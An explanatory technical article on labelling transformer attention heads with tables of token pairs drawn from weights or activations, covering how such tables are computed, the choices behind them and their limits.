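# Labelling attention heads by the token pairs they map: how the tables are made and how far to trust them

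## What a table of token pairs says about an attention head

An attention head is a small unit inside a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models. A large model has hundreds or thousands of heads, and each one moves information from earlier places in a text to later ones. Researchers often summarize what a head does with a short table of word pairs, such as France → Paris and Egypt → Cairo, and a label drawn from the table, such as "maps countries to capitals". The pairs come either from the model's weights (the numbers set by training) or from observing the model as it processes text. Such a table is easy to make but harder to interpret than it looks, because each row is a conditional statement about one part of the head. Understanding the condition requires some knowledge of how a head works.

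### Tokens, embeddings and the residual stream

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed list called the vocabulary. GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of open models used in much of this research, have vocabularies of about 50,000 tokens, and Llama 3.1 has about 130,000. A leading space is usually part of the token, so "week" with a space in front, "week" without one, and "Week" are all separate entries.

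Two matrices connect tokens to the model's internal vectors. The embedding matrix $E$ has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and the model begins by replacing each token of the text with its row, a vector of $d$ numbers. The unembedding matrix $U$ has one column per token, and the dot product of the model's final vector with a column gives that token's logit, a raw score for how likely the token is to come next. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for both steps, while other models use two.

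Each position in the text has a running vector, called the residual stream, which starts as an embedding. Each layer reads from this vector and adds its result back in. Some of these additions come from attention heads and some from MLPs, small networks that work on each position separately. The final vector is the sum of the original embedding and the layers' additions, so we can examine how a single head's contribution affects the logits.

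*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) starts with a model that has no layers. The model embeds a token and immediately unembeds it, so at best it can learn which tokens tend to follow which. The product of its embedding and unembedding matrices is a table of token pairs, with entries like Barack → Obama. A head's table is made the same way, but with the head's own weights multiplied in between the two matrices.

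### The two halves of a head

At each position, a head scores the current position and all earlier ones and turns the scores into shares of attention that add up to one. It then mixes the vectors from those positions in those proportions, transforms the mix, and adds the result to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that separate products of weight matrices control these two operations. The QK (query-key) circuit determines where the head reads from, and the OV (output-value) circuit determines what it writes.

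Write $X$ for the matrix of residual-stream vectors, one row per position, and $H$ for the number of heads in the layer. The QK circuit produces the attention pattern $A$:

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{X\,W_{QK}\,X^{T}}{\sqrt{d/H}}\right)$$

The entry $A_{ij}$ is the share of attention that position $i$ gives to position $j$ (a mask, left out here, blocks positions that come later in the text). The OV circuit then produces the head's output $Y$:

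$$Y = A\,X\,W_{VO}$$

Row $i$ of $Y$ is the vector that the head adds at position $i$. Neither $W_{QK}$ nor $W_{VO}$ depends on the text.

Elhage and colleagues use a thought experiment to justify treating the halves separately. They imagine running the model once to record every attention pattern, then running it again with those patterns frozen. In their simplified models, which have no MLPs, the logits on the second run are a linear function of the tokens.

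The QK half is fairly easy to look at, because anyone can plot an attention pattern. *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) calls the OV half the opaque one: what it carries is a dense vector, and nothing forces any of the coordinates to match something a person could name. The token-pair table is a way around this. Put the embedding matrix in front of $W_{VO}$ and the unembedding matrix behind it, and the nameless coordinates disappear:

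$$M = E\,W_{VO}\,U$$

$M$ has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The entry $M_{s,t}$ measures how strongly the head promotes token $t$ when it reads token $s$. A vocabulary of 50,000 gives 2.5 billion entries per head, and a published table shows a few dozen of the prominent ones. The entries are far from independent, because everything the head reads passes through a vector of often just 64 or 128 numbers. This is why $M$ has patterns at all, and it is probably also one reason stray pairs appear next to sensible ones.

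### A real table

Pythia 6.9B has 32 layers with 32 heads each. The rows below belong to head 11 of layer 16, written 16.11. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (Elhelo and Geva, 2024) derives them from the weights with a method called MAPS.

| Source token | Five highest-scoring target tokens |
|---|---|
| week | month, months, month, months, season |
| weeks | months, month, summer, season, year |
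| month | year, Year, year, Year, yearly |
| years | decade, decades, aging, century, life |
| overnight | month, week, weeks, acci, months |

The tokens that look repeated are distinct, but the difference between them, typically a leading space, isn't visible in print. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, wrote the label, which describes the inputs as time periods and the mapping as "often extending them into longer periods", as in weeks to months and months to years.

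That description fits most of the table reasonably well. It fits "overnight" less well, since that word is hardly a unit of time and one of its targets is the fragment "acci". It also doesn't account for "aging" and "life", which are associated with "years" but are not the next unit up. The table lists targets in order but without scores, so we can't tell by how much "month" outscores "season".

### What one row means

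Suppose a model is about to predict the next token after the invented text "The visa lasts one week, not one". The query token is the second "one", at the position the head attends from. The source token is "week", which the head attends to. The target token is "month", whose probability the head's output raises.

Papers use different names for these tokens. Elhage and colleagues call the query token "destination" and the target token "out", and they call the pattern a skip-trigram because the source can lie any distance back. "Key" usually refers to the source token as the QK circuit handles it. Elhelo and Geva use "source" and "target" as here, and their tables have no query token. In *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022) print each pair as input token and output token, and note that the pairs would be reversed without a transposition. The order of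 a pair is therefore worth checking before interpreting it.

What a table means also depends on which circuit it describes. Dar and colleagues also print tables for $W_{QK}$, where one head of GPT-2 large pairs "tonight" with "Friday" and "tomorrow" with "postpone". Those pairs concern which token attends to which, not what the head then writes.

The row week → month in an OV table means that *if* head 16.11 attends to a position that holds "week", the vector it adds at the query position raises the logit of "month" more than that of any other token. The increase is $A_{ij} \times M_{s,t}$, the share of attention times the table entry, so at 2% attention it is a fiftieth of what it would be at full attention.

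Even this conditional statement relies on approximations. It assumes that the vector at the "week" position still represents only the word "week", although many earlier layers have added to it by layer 16. It also assumes that the head's output goes directly to the unembedding matrix. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, says the main limitation of all such projections is the assumption that vectors in the middle of a model share a space with the output vocabulary. This assumption seems to be least accurate in early layers. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) reports that the top tokens of heads in middle and late layers are relatively easy to interpret (one head has many politics-related tokens, another has personal pronouns) and that those of early heads are harder. The formula for $M$ also leaves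 out the head's bias terms, which are constants the model adds regardless of the input.

### What a row leaves out

The table's biggest omission is when the head attends to a given token. Head 16.11 might attend to "week" in every text that contains the word, only in some rare construction, or almost never, and the table would look the same. Elhelo and Geva list this among their limitations, since their method uses $W_{VO}$ and sets $W_{QK}$ aside. Adding a QK table would help only partly. As the methods page *B03 — OV / QK Decomposition* notes, the QK weights establish a built-in preference, but checking whether it shows on relevant inputs requires looking at the model's activations.

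A row also doesn't show what happens after the head writes its output. Later layers may build on that output, cancel it, or ignore it. The explanatory note *Query-Key and Output-Value Circuits* describes a similar limit of attention plots, since a head can attend to the right token and write something irrelevant. On that account, a claim about mechanism needs to cover what the head wrote, whether later components read it, and whether changing it changes the behaviour in question.

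The table above shows only five of some 50,000 source tokens, and a polysemantic head, one with several unrelated functions, could have quite different rows elsewhere in $M$. Several heads can also share one function. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) studied a model with a textbook "previous token head", which puts most of its attention on the token just before. Other heads in that model also gave that position substantial attention. Part of the weights behind this behaviour spanned several heads, and removing it destroyed the attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had shown it clearly. This example concerns the QK side, but any summary that takes heads one at a time could miss the same kind of sharing.

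### Features as an alternative to tokens

A table of token pairs can only show relations between single tokens. Elhelo and Geva expect it to miss idioms and anything to do with position. Some researchers therefore use learned features in place of tokens. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rebuild a model's internal vectors as sums of a few directions from a long list. Each direction is a feature. Ideally, a feature is active on passages that share something recognisable, such as being in French or quoting someone, and a person or (more often) a language model writes a short description of it from those passages. The vocabulary can also help identify a feature. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* describes a "food" feature that researchers identified by projecting its direction through the unembedding matrix and reading the top tokens. A feature pair is a table row that joins two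 features. It can cover things no token names, but it requires more interpretation because its entries are descriptions that a person or model had to guess.

### How the practice grew

Elhage and colleagues made the first tables of this kind for very small transformers, with one or two attention layers. For a given source token, they listed the strongest query tokens and the strongest target tokens side by side. Much of what they found was copying. By one of their summary statistics, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model mainly raised the probability of the token they attended to. Interpreting other entries required outside knowledge. For example, when "Israel" appeared earlier in the text, one head made "nes" more likely to follow "K", as in "Knesset". They selected these examples, but also linked to uncurated lists of the largest entries.

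Dar and colleagues applied the idea to full GPT-2 models, including their MLPs. They went through the 384 heads of GPT-2 medium, picked some by hand, and printed the fifty highest-scoring pairs for each under headings such as "Gender", "Geography" and "British Spelling". In the "British Spelling" head, "realise", "colour" and "organise" all map to "Whilst". The list for a geography head in the smaller GPT-2 base includes Saudi → Arabia and Tamil → Nadu, but also Brisbane → enegger. These tables are striking, but they don't show how common such tidy patterns are, because the heads were picked by hand.

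According to Elhelo and Geva, researchers for a while used the projections mostly to check heads they had found by other means. Elhelo and Geva made the table the primary tool. Instead of picking heads by hand, they ran the procedure on all 2,224 heads of GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B and had GPT-4o name any pattern it could find.

*Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) argues that giving heads discrete names, like entries in a dictionary, hides how they relate to one another, and that the names fit poorly because heads do more than one thing. Testing can show that a head has several functions, but it helps less with the relations between heads, which a table for a single head can't show.

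Making a reliable claim from a head's weights takes three steps: extracting the token pairs, naming the pattern, and testing the label. The table for head 16.11 shows the results of the first two steps.

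## Extracting token pairs from weights and from text

A researcher can get the pairs for a head's table from the model's weights or from text. The first method multiplies the head's weights with the model's embedding matrices, which scores every possible pair without running the model. The second runs the model on a corpus and records what the head attends to. Both methods involve choices that the finished table doesn't show, and changing some of them replaces nearly every row.

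### Building M and reading a row

The weight-based route starts from $M = E\,W_{VO}\,U$, whose 2.5 billion entries don't all need to be stored. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* notes that although $W_{VO}$ is a large square matrix, its rank is only the head's inner dimension, which is 64 in GPT-2 xl. It is therefore the product of a matrix $W_V$ that reduces a vector of 1,600 numbers to 64 and a matrix $W_O$ that expands the 64 back to 1,600. $E\,W_V$ and $W_O\,U$ have about 3.2 million numbers each, and any row of $M$ can be computed quickly by multiplying the matching row of $E\,W_V$ by $W_O\,U$.

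Row $s$, written $\mathbf{m}_s$, contains the score of every target token for source token $s$. The highest-scoring tokens are those the head promotes most when it attends to $s$, and the lowest-scoring are those it suppresses most. A column shows which source tokens make the head promote a given target. If the head just copies the source token, the large entries are on the diagonal. To make a table, one picks some source tokens, keeps the few highest-scoring targets in each row, and prints the strings.

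### Variants of the formula

The right-hand matrix can be the unembedding $U$ or the transposed embedding $E^T$. The choice matters only when a model learns the two separately, which GPT-2 does not. With $E^T$, an entry measures how much the head's output resembles the input vector of token $t$. With $U$, it measures how much $t$'s logit changes if the output goes straight to the end of the model. $U$ is therefore better suited to claims like "promotes Paris", which are about logits. Elhelo and Geva use $U$, following a suggestion by Elhage and colleagues that it is more faithful when the matrices differ. The drawback is that it relies on the output vocabulary to decode vectors from the middle of the model. One could defend $E^T$ for heads whose output mainly feeds other heads, but it has no direct connection to the prediction.

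On the left, the table can use either the raw embeddings or the embeddings after they pass through the model's first MLP. Heads after the first layer never receive raw embeddings, and the first MLP processes each position separately, so including it probably gives a more realistic input with little extra work. Elhelo and Geva included it, along with the layer norm that precedes it, for five of their six models. They left it out for first-layer heads, which come before any MLP, and for Llama-3.1 70B, where they got better results without it. The step therefore isn't a safe default, and deciding whether to include it based on the results is a form of tuning. Anyone comparing tables across models needs to know which version each one uses.

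Layer norm centres a vector, rescales it to a standard length and multiplies each coordinate by a learned number. These models apply it before each attention layer and again before the unembedding, but the plain formula for $M$ omits both steps. Rescaling multiplies a whole row by one number, so it affects comparisons between rows but not the order of targets within a row. The learned multipliers can, however, change that order. Elhelo and Geva mention a variant that applies the final layer norm to the rows of $E\,W_{VO}$. This only loosely imitates the model, which normalizes the sum of everything in the residual stream, and one head's output is a small part of that sum. Normalizing the output alone makes a weak output look as large as a strong one.

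The formula also omits the biases. With the value bias $b_V$ included, the head's output at position $i$ is

$$\sum_j A_{ij}\,(x_j W_V + b_V)\,W_O = \Big(\sum_j A_{ij}\,x_j\Big) W_{VO} + b_V W_O$$

because the attention shares add up to one. The bias contributes the same vector whatever the head reads, so putting it into $M$ would add one fixed row to every row. The same few tokens might then appear near the top everywhere and hide the part that depends on the source. For a table of pairs, leaving the biases out seems right. For predicting what the head writes on a given text it isn't, and Elhelo and Geva put the value bias back when they compare the table with actual outputs.

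### The parallel table for the QK circuit

The same construction works for the QK circuit:

$$M_{QK} = E\,W_{QK}\,E^T$$

Both outer matrices are $E$ because the head reads both tokens in the pair. Each row corresponds to a query token and each column to a source token. The entries are scores before the softmax, so only differences within a row matter. For example, adding 5 to every score in a row would not change the attention pattern.

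This table ignores position, which matters more here than in the OV case. Llama 3.1 and Mistral-7B, for example, use rotary encoding, which rotates each key in many planes by an angle proportional to its position, at a different rate in each plane (Oskin, 2026, *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*). The model rotates queries the same way, so $M_{QK}$ gives the score for a query and a source at distance zero, and the true score changes as they move apart. A head that always attends to the previous token could have a QK table full of meaningless word pairs.

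McCormick (2025), in *Inspecting Head Behavior through Pattern Projections*, proposes a variation that multiplies an input embedding by the combined query-key matrix to get a "pattern vector", then ranks the vocabulary embeddings by cosine similarity to it. Cosine similarity ignores the length of each embedding, so a token can't rank highly just because its embedding is long. But the head uses a dot product, so the ranking can differ from the order of its actual scores.

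The two circuits can also go into a single ranking. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) takes the 100 sources with the highest value score (how strongly the source promotes a given output), finds the 100 queries that attend most to each, and sorts the resulting 10,000 pairs by the product of the value score and the attention score. The outputs are learned features rather than tokens, but in the first layer of GPT-2 small the inputs correspond directly to tokens. For one output in that layer, the source "If" has a value score of 0.139, and its best query, "then", has an attention score of 0.132. The source "Both" has a value score of 0.108, and its best query, the fragment "én", has an attention score of 0.076.

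The value score for "If" is about 1.3 times the score for "Both". The product for "If" is 2.2 times as large, which makes "If … then" clearly the pair to look at. All three passages printed for this output contain that pair. Multiplying the scores assumes that the same properties of a token determine both where the head attends and what it outputs. Friedman and colleagues point out that this assumption can fail, for example when position determines the attention and meaning determines the output.

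### Choosing which rows to print

Because $M$ has some 50,000 rows, the rule for picking rows probably matters more than any detail of the formula. Dar and colleagues made their lists of fifty pairs by taking the largest entries in the whole matrix. Elhelo and Geva see two drawbacks to this rule. Tokens with long embedding vectors get large scores whatever the head does, and the top entries may all come from a few rows, or even one.

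They pick source tokens first, by how strongly the head transforms them. For a token $t$ with embedding $\mathbf{e}_t$, the saliency ratio is

$$\sigma_t(W_{VO}) = \frac{\lVert \mathbf{e}_t W_{VO} \rVert}{\lVert \mathbf{e}_t \rVert}$$

that is, the length of the vector after the head's transformation divided by its length before. They keep the tokens with the highest ratios and print the top targets from each of those rows.

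A toy model with two-dimensional vectors shows the difference. France has the embedding (1, 0), Egypt has (0, 1), and a rare token has the long vector (4, 3). The unembedding vectors are (1, 0) for Paris and (0, 1) for Cairo, and the head's weights are

$$W_{VO} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & -0.3 \\ -0.3 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}$$

For the rare token, the Paris entry is 4 × 0.7 − 3 × 0.3 = 1.9 and the Cairo entry is −4 × 0.3 + 3 × 0.7 = 0.9. The output vector (1.9, 0.9) has length 2.10, and the embedding has length 5.

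| Source token | Paris | Cairo | Length before | Length after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 0.7 | −0.3 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Egypt | −0.3 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Rare token | 1.9 | 0.9 | 5 | 2.10 | 0.42 |

The two largest entries both belong to the rare token, so the first rule would give a two-row table of rare token → Paris and rare token → Cairo, which would not suggest a capitals head. Selecting by the ratio gives France and Egypt, whose top targets are Paris and Cairo. This happens because the head keeps the difference between the two coordinates at full strength and shrinks what they have in common to 0.4 of its size. The rare token's coordinates are nearly equal, so the head shrinks most of it.

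Layer norm gives some independent support for the ratio, because a real model would rescale the rare token's vector before it reached the head. Scaled to length 1, the vector is (0.8, 0.6), the token's two entries in the matrix fall to 0.38 and 0.18, and the largest entries become France → Paris and Egypt → Cairo. Ranking raw entries therefore goes wrong partly because the plain formula omits this rescaling. Normalizing the embeddings would fix that part of the problem, but a single row could still fill the list.

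The ratio also has a weakness, because it doesn't depend on $U$. Suppose the toy model had a third coordinate that the head passed on unchanged, and the unembedding vectors for Paris and Cairo were both zero in it. A token at (0, 0, 1) would have a ratio of 1, the highest of all, and a row of zeros. With 50,000 unembedding vectors, a real model is unlikely to have a direction in which all of them are zero, but a head could well write strongly in directions that matter to later layers and hardly affect the logits. The ratio would then select tokens whose rows are mostly noise.

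In GPT-2 xl, Elhelo and Geva compared the sets that the two rules produce for each head and found an average Jaccard similarity (the number of shared items divided by the number of distinct items across both sets) of 0.01. Two sets of 30 items that shared just one would score higher, at 1/59, or about 0.017. The two rules therefore give almost entirely different tables for the same head. A label drawn from one table could fail to describe the other, and a published table is hard to interpret without knowing which rule produced it. The comparison doesn't show which table is better.

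Elhelo and Geva also choose how many rows to keep. They take 30 source tokens and 5 targets for each, or 150 entries. Thirty tokens is about 0.06% of a vocabulary of 50,000. The number of distinct source words is lower still, because the vocabulary has many versions of the same word. In the excerpt they print for head 16.11, nine of the eleven rows have some form of "week" or "month" as their source. Merging such duplicates before picking the 30 would be an easy way to see more of the head's mappings.

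How well thirty rows can represent a head depends on how selective the head is, which $M$ can help estimate. Elhelo and Geva compute the skewness of the ratios across the vocabulary, which is high when the head acts strongly on a few tokens and weakly on the rest. They also count how many different tokens appear as the top target in some row. For this count they normalize the columns of $U$, since a target with a long unembedding vector would otherwise be the top target in too many rows. For reference, they suggest that a head mapping everything to a capitalized word with a leading space could reach 25% of GPT-2 xl's vocabulary. They find that skewness rises and then drops sharply within the early layers before levelling off, while the number of distinct top targets mostly shrinks with depth. They hypothesize that early heads show their function on fewer inputs and that later heads map many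 inputs to a small set of outputs. If so, the thirty most salient tokens are a reasonable sample for some early heads but a rather arbitrary one for many later heads.

### Scoring heads on a known relation

The procedure also works in reverse. Instead of asking what a head does, one can start from a relation, such as country to capital, and ask which heads implement it. This requires a dataset $\mathcal{D}_R$ of pairs that express the relation $R$. The relation score is the share of pairs whose target is among the top $k$ tokens in the source's row:

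$$\phi_R(M) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_R|} \sum_{(s,t)\in \mathcal{D}_R} \mathbb{1}\big[t \in \mathrm{topk}(\mathbf{m}_s)\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. In the toy model with $k = 1$, the pairs France → Paris and Egypt → Cairo both count, so the score is 1. The rare token has no effect because it isn't in the dataset. Embedding length has no effect either, because making a source vector longer doesn't reorder its row. However, the score discards the margin. When $k$ is 10, a target in tenth place counts as much as one in first, and a target in eleventh place doesn't count.

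Elhelo and Geva assembled 20 relations in four categories: algorithmic (word to first letter), knowledge (country to capital), linguistic (adjective to comparative) and translation (English to French or Spanish). They scored every head in six models: GPT-2 xl, Phi-2, Pythia 6.9B and 12B, and Llama-3.1 8B and 70B. They put a space before each word and dropped every pair in which either word took more than one token. If a model had 30 or fewer pairs left for a relation, they dropped that relation for that model. This filtering left 45 country-to-capital pairs for Llama-3.1 but only 32 for Pythia, and it left both translation sets only for Llama.

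For GPT-2 xl, Phi-2 and Pythia, $k$ is 10, except for the two copying relations, where it is 1 to make the test stricter. For Llama-3.1 the values are 25 and 3, because its larger vocabulary has more tokens for the same idea. For example, "Hallo", "Bonjour" and "Hola" can all take up places in the Llama-3.1 row for "Hello". The values 10 and 25 are roughly proportionate to vocabulary size, since each is about 0.02% of its vocabulary (50,000 and 130,000 tokens).

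A head counts as implementing a relation if its score is at least 15%. This threshold was chosen after trying several values and comparing the results with random matrices. It is low. For country to capital in Pythia, 5 of 32 pairs are enough, so a head that misses 27 capitals gets the same label as the best head in Pythia 6.9B, which scores 97%. In Llama-3.1 8B, the best head for this relation scores 49%.

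Some heads instead lower the probability of the expected answer. To find these suppression heads, Elhelo and Geva look for the target among the top $k$ tokens of $-\mathbf{m}_s$, which are the tokens with the lowest entries in the original row. The table gives the number of heads that promote the target, then the number that suppress it.

| Model | Name copying | Country to capital | Adjective to comparative | Word to first letter | Word to homophone |
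|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 xl | 71 / 23 | 60 / 19 | 45 / 11 | 4 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Phi-2 | 25 / 9 | 17 / 8 | 47 / 29 | 5 / 2 | 0 / 0 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 27 / 9 | 26 / 5 | 27 / 15 | 13 / 2 | 0 / 0 |
| Pythia 12B | 23 / 7 | 31 / 5 | 28 / 19 | 13 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 3 / 3 | 5 / 1 | 8 / 5 | 15 / 9 | 0 / 1 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 14 / 8 | 26 / 10 | 25 / 13 | 19 / 11 | 2 / 1 |

The 60 capital heads in GPT-2 xl are 5% of its 1,200 heads, while the 26 in Llama-3.1 70B are about 0.5% of its 5,120. The larger model may use a smaller share of its heads for this mapping, but comparisons within one model are safer than comparisons between models, because the Llama models were tested with different values of $k$ and different datasets, and the analysis of the 70B model also left out the first MLP.

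Between 11% (in both Llama models) and 38% (in GPT-2 xl) of the classified heads cover relations from more than one category, and between 20% and 36% suppress at least one relation. In Llama-3.1, neighbouring heads often implement the same relation or its suppressed form. These models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of key and value weights. The matrices $M$ for those heads share $W_V$ and differ only in $W_O$, so some resemblance is expected.

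The scores recover heads that researchers had found by other means. An earlier study of how GPT-2 small fills in a missing name had identified three heads that copy names and two that suppress them. All five pass the threshold for the matching relation, as do 21 other name-copying heads. The earlier study had listed six of those 21 as backups, though the score misses one backup head of each kind. The other fifteen may be name-copying heads that the original task didn't use, since the score measures what a head would write, not how often it does so.

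The reverse procedure can only find relations that someone thought to list. A dataset of whole words would also miss word fragments that the salient-token procedure finds. For example, the salient tokens for head 15.3 of Pythia 6.9B include "osevelt" and "afka", both of which map to plausible years.

### Collecting attention from text

The text-based route starts by running the model on a corpus, which gives an attention pattern $A$ for every head and passage. Each weight in $A$ can be treated as an edge from the query token to the source token. A single passage of 2,048 tokens has about 2.1 million edges per head, or 2.1 billion across the 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B, so in practice one keeps running averages and a short list of extreme cases.

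These edges pair a query token with a source token, as in a QK table. Getting source → target pairs from text requires passing the vector at the attended position through $W_{VO}$ and then $U$, and looking at the top tokens. Because this uses the vector at that position instead of the token's embedding, the result may differ from the token's row of $M$. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* notes that projecting head outputs this way shows what a head passes on, such as a copied name.

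### Dropping attention sinks

Any ranking of source tokens first has to correct for attention sinks. The softmax makes each position's attention weights sum to one, so even when no token is relevant to a head, its attention has to go somewhere, usually to the first token. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that the first token frequently receives the maximum attention in 98% of heads in LLaMA and other widely used models. A raw ranking would therefore look almost the same for every head.

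Oskin measured how much attention goes to sinks in a census of Mistral-7B's heads. He used 100 windows of 2,048 tokens from four Project Gutenberg novels and recorded attention at 102,400 query positions. About 60% of all attention went to sinks, with a peak of 84% in layer 2 and a low of 35–39% in layers 0 and 13. In the layers he tested, redirecting a head's sink attention evenly to the 64 most recent positions hurt the model more than silencing the head. This is good evidence that attention to a sink is a way of doing nothing, and it justifies leaving sink attention out of a table.

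There is no agreed rule for what counts as a sink. The simplest rule treats position zero as the only sink. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) defines sink mass as the share of attention on that position, averaged over all queries except the first, which can only attend to itself. In a text of 160 tokens, a sink mass of 0.5 is about eighty times an even share.

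The survey defines a sink as a token that receives more total attention than the average token by some large factor, and gives 1,000 as an example. That factor can't work for short texts. A token receives one unit of attention on average and at most one unit from each position, so no token in a text of under 1,000 tokens could qualify.

Oskin's rule is the broadest. It excludes the beginning-of-sequence token, the first 64 positions, every newline, and any token that receives more than 5% of the attention in its window. This probably removes some genuine reads. Sinks tend to have very long residual vectors, and he measured the first newline's at 712 times the typical length, but later newlines had ordinary ones. Some heads attend to newlines for a purpose, such as tracking line width, and the table would omit that behaviour under this rule.

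Rescaling the remaining weights to add up to one after removing the sinks makes a position where the head was nearly off count as much as one where it was fully on. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) gives the algebra. The vector that a head writes after reading the first token is close to zero, so the head's output is approximately the rescaled average over the other tokens, multiplied by the share of attention that didn't go to the sink. Rescaling alone leaves out that share.

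### Ranking the remaining edges

The most common ranking is by mean attention. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool built at Anthropic for browsing a model's attention heads. For each head, the tool lists the top query tokens and the top source tokens separately, each ranked by mean attention. For one head in Claude Haiku 3.5, an Anthropic model, both lists are mostly place names, but they don't show which places attend to which.

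We can also average attention over positions within a document. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) defines a head's marginal attention as the attention that each input position receives from it, averaged over the output positions with adjustable weights. This summarises what the head attends to in a given text but discards the query tokens. The choice of weights matters because, in a model whose positions attend only backwards, more positions can attend to early tokens than to late ones, so a plain average over all positions favours the beginning of the text.

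The alternative is to rank edges by output size, $A_{ij}\,\lVert x_j W_{VO} \rVert$, the length of the vector the head writes because of that edge. Luger and colleagues select pairs of query and source tokens this way to see whether a head has several behaviours. The toy model illustrates how the rankings differ. Suppose a head writes a vector of length 0.01 when it reads the first token, 0.76 for France, and 0.42 for the rare token after rescaling. The head gives the first token 70% of its attention at position A and 97% at position B.

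| Position | Source token | Attention | Rescaled without the sink | Output size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | First token | 0.70 | – | 0.007 |
| A | France | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.152 |
| A | Rare token | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.042 |
| B | First token | 0.97 | – | 0.010 |
| B | France | 0.02 | 0.67 | 0.015 |
| B | Rare token | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.004 |

The rescaled weights are identical at A and B, even though the head writes ten times as much at A. Output size preserves this difference. Ranking by output size also moves the sink down without a special rule, though at B the first token still ranks above the rare one. Dropping the sinks and ranking the rest by output size seems like the best default, although output size doesn't show whether the vector affects the prediction.

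Either measure has to be averaged or summed over the occurrences of each pair. Averaging favours pairs that occur once or twice with high attention, while summing favours common words. Requiring a minimum number of occurrences before averaging is a sensible compromise, but the minimum is arbitrary, and changing it adds rare pairs to the table or removes them.

### What depends on the corpus and the cut-offs

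A table made from text describes how a head behaves on that text. This is partly an advantage, since the salient tokens in a table made from weights may rarely occur in practice. But anything rare in the corpus will be missing from the table. Luger and colleagues found no multiple-choice questions among the top examples for a head that earlier work had linked to answering them, presumably because such questions are rare in general text.

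One check is to split the corpus and see whether the results agree. Oskin did this for a group of 16 heads that read from an earlier occurrence of the current word. He selected them on one half of the novels, then repeated the selection on the other half, and 13 of the 16 appeared both times. This suggests that the selection is not mostly sampling noise, but both halves are fiction, so it doesn't show whether the same heads would stand out in code or chat transcripts.

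In Oskin's census, half of the attention left after removing the sinks goes to the query's own token or to the 64 tokens before it. Content words further back receive 18%, and function words further back receive 17%. A list of top pairs that ignores distance is therefore likely to contain many words that follow each other in any English text. A list restricted to distant pairs would look very different. Oskin points out that these attention shares hold only for windows of 2,048 tokens.

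He also sorted each head's attention into twelve operations, such as reading the previous token or reading far content. For the median head, the largest operation covers only 23% of the attention outside the sinks. If that is typical, a single ranked list will usually mix several kinds of edge, and the top rows may all come from whichever kind has the most extreme values.

### Sorting attention patterns at scale

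One way around this is to group the patterns before looking at any tokens. Katzy, Popescu and colleagues did so for StarCoder2, a family of open models that write code, in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026). They treated each attention pattern as a 256 by 256 pixel greyscale image and used 72 million of them to train a masked autoencoder, a network that learns by filling in hidden parts of an image. In this case, half of each pattern was hidden. Training took under 100 GPU hours.

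They kept the sinks but took the logarithm of every weight before training, because a small number of tokens receive most of the attention. The logarithm keeps the weights in the same order but narrows the gap between large and small ones. A version trained without it failed to reconstruct the hidden parts, which suggests that sinks can dominate an automated method as they do a ranked list.

The trained network turns each pattern into a vector of 512 numbers. Katzy and colleagues collected patterns on eleven tasks with 10,000 inputs each. Nine tasks were specific completions in Java files, such as predicting a variable name, a closing bracket or the end of a line. The other two were controls, one with randomly chosen gaps in code and one with random tokens in place of code. This gave 79 million patterns for the smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, and 211 million for the largest, with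 15 billion. Clustering them together would have taken too much computation, so they clustered each head's 110,000 or so patterns separately.

Some clusters match known shapes, such as diagonal bands near the current position and vertical lines where many positions attend to one token. Others contain nested squares that, to the researchers' knowledge, nobody had described before. On random tokens, the squares disappeared but at least one diagonal pattern remained. A diagonal is therefore weak evidence that a head responds to the content of the text. The same random-token control would take little compute for a table of token pairs.

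The clusters carry some information about the model's behaviour. Katzy and colleagues trained a classifier to predict from them whether a completion was correct, using samples that were half correct and half incorrect. Its accuracy ranged from 55% to 70% depending on the task, and for several tasks it was only slightly better than guessing. When they silenced a few of the heads that the classifier relied on most, the 15B model got up to 271 more end-of-line tokens right, out of 2,000 cases. Silencing too many made every previously correct answer wrong.

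The system doesn't produce token pairs. It sorts patterns by shape, and converting a pattern to an image discards the identity of the tokens. It also has fixed inputs of 256 tokens, covers only Java, and puts similar squares into different clusters when their sizes differ. Katzy and colleagues describe it as a way to find heads that merit closer study, not as an explanation of them. For someone making a table, the most useful part may be the clustering by head. Ranking token pairs within each cluster would keep a head's different behaviours separate, whereas the strongest behaviour would dominate a pooled ranking.

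## Extracting pairs of learned features instead of tokens

A table of token pairs is less accurate for heads in deeper layers, because earlier layers have added information from other positions to the vectors that a head reads. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) gives an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model reads "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally", the position of "Sally" has one active feature for names of aunts and uncles and another for tokens right after "Aunt". Neither is a property of the token "Sally" by itself, so a token table can't include them.

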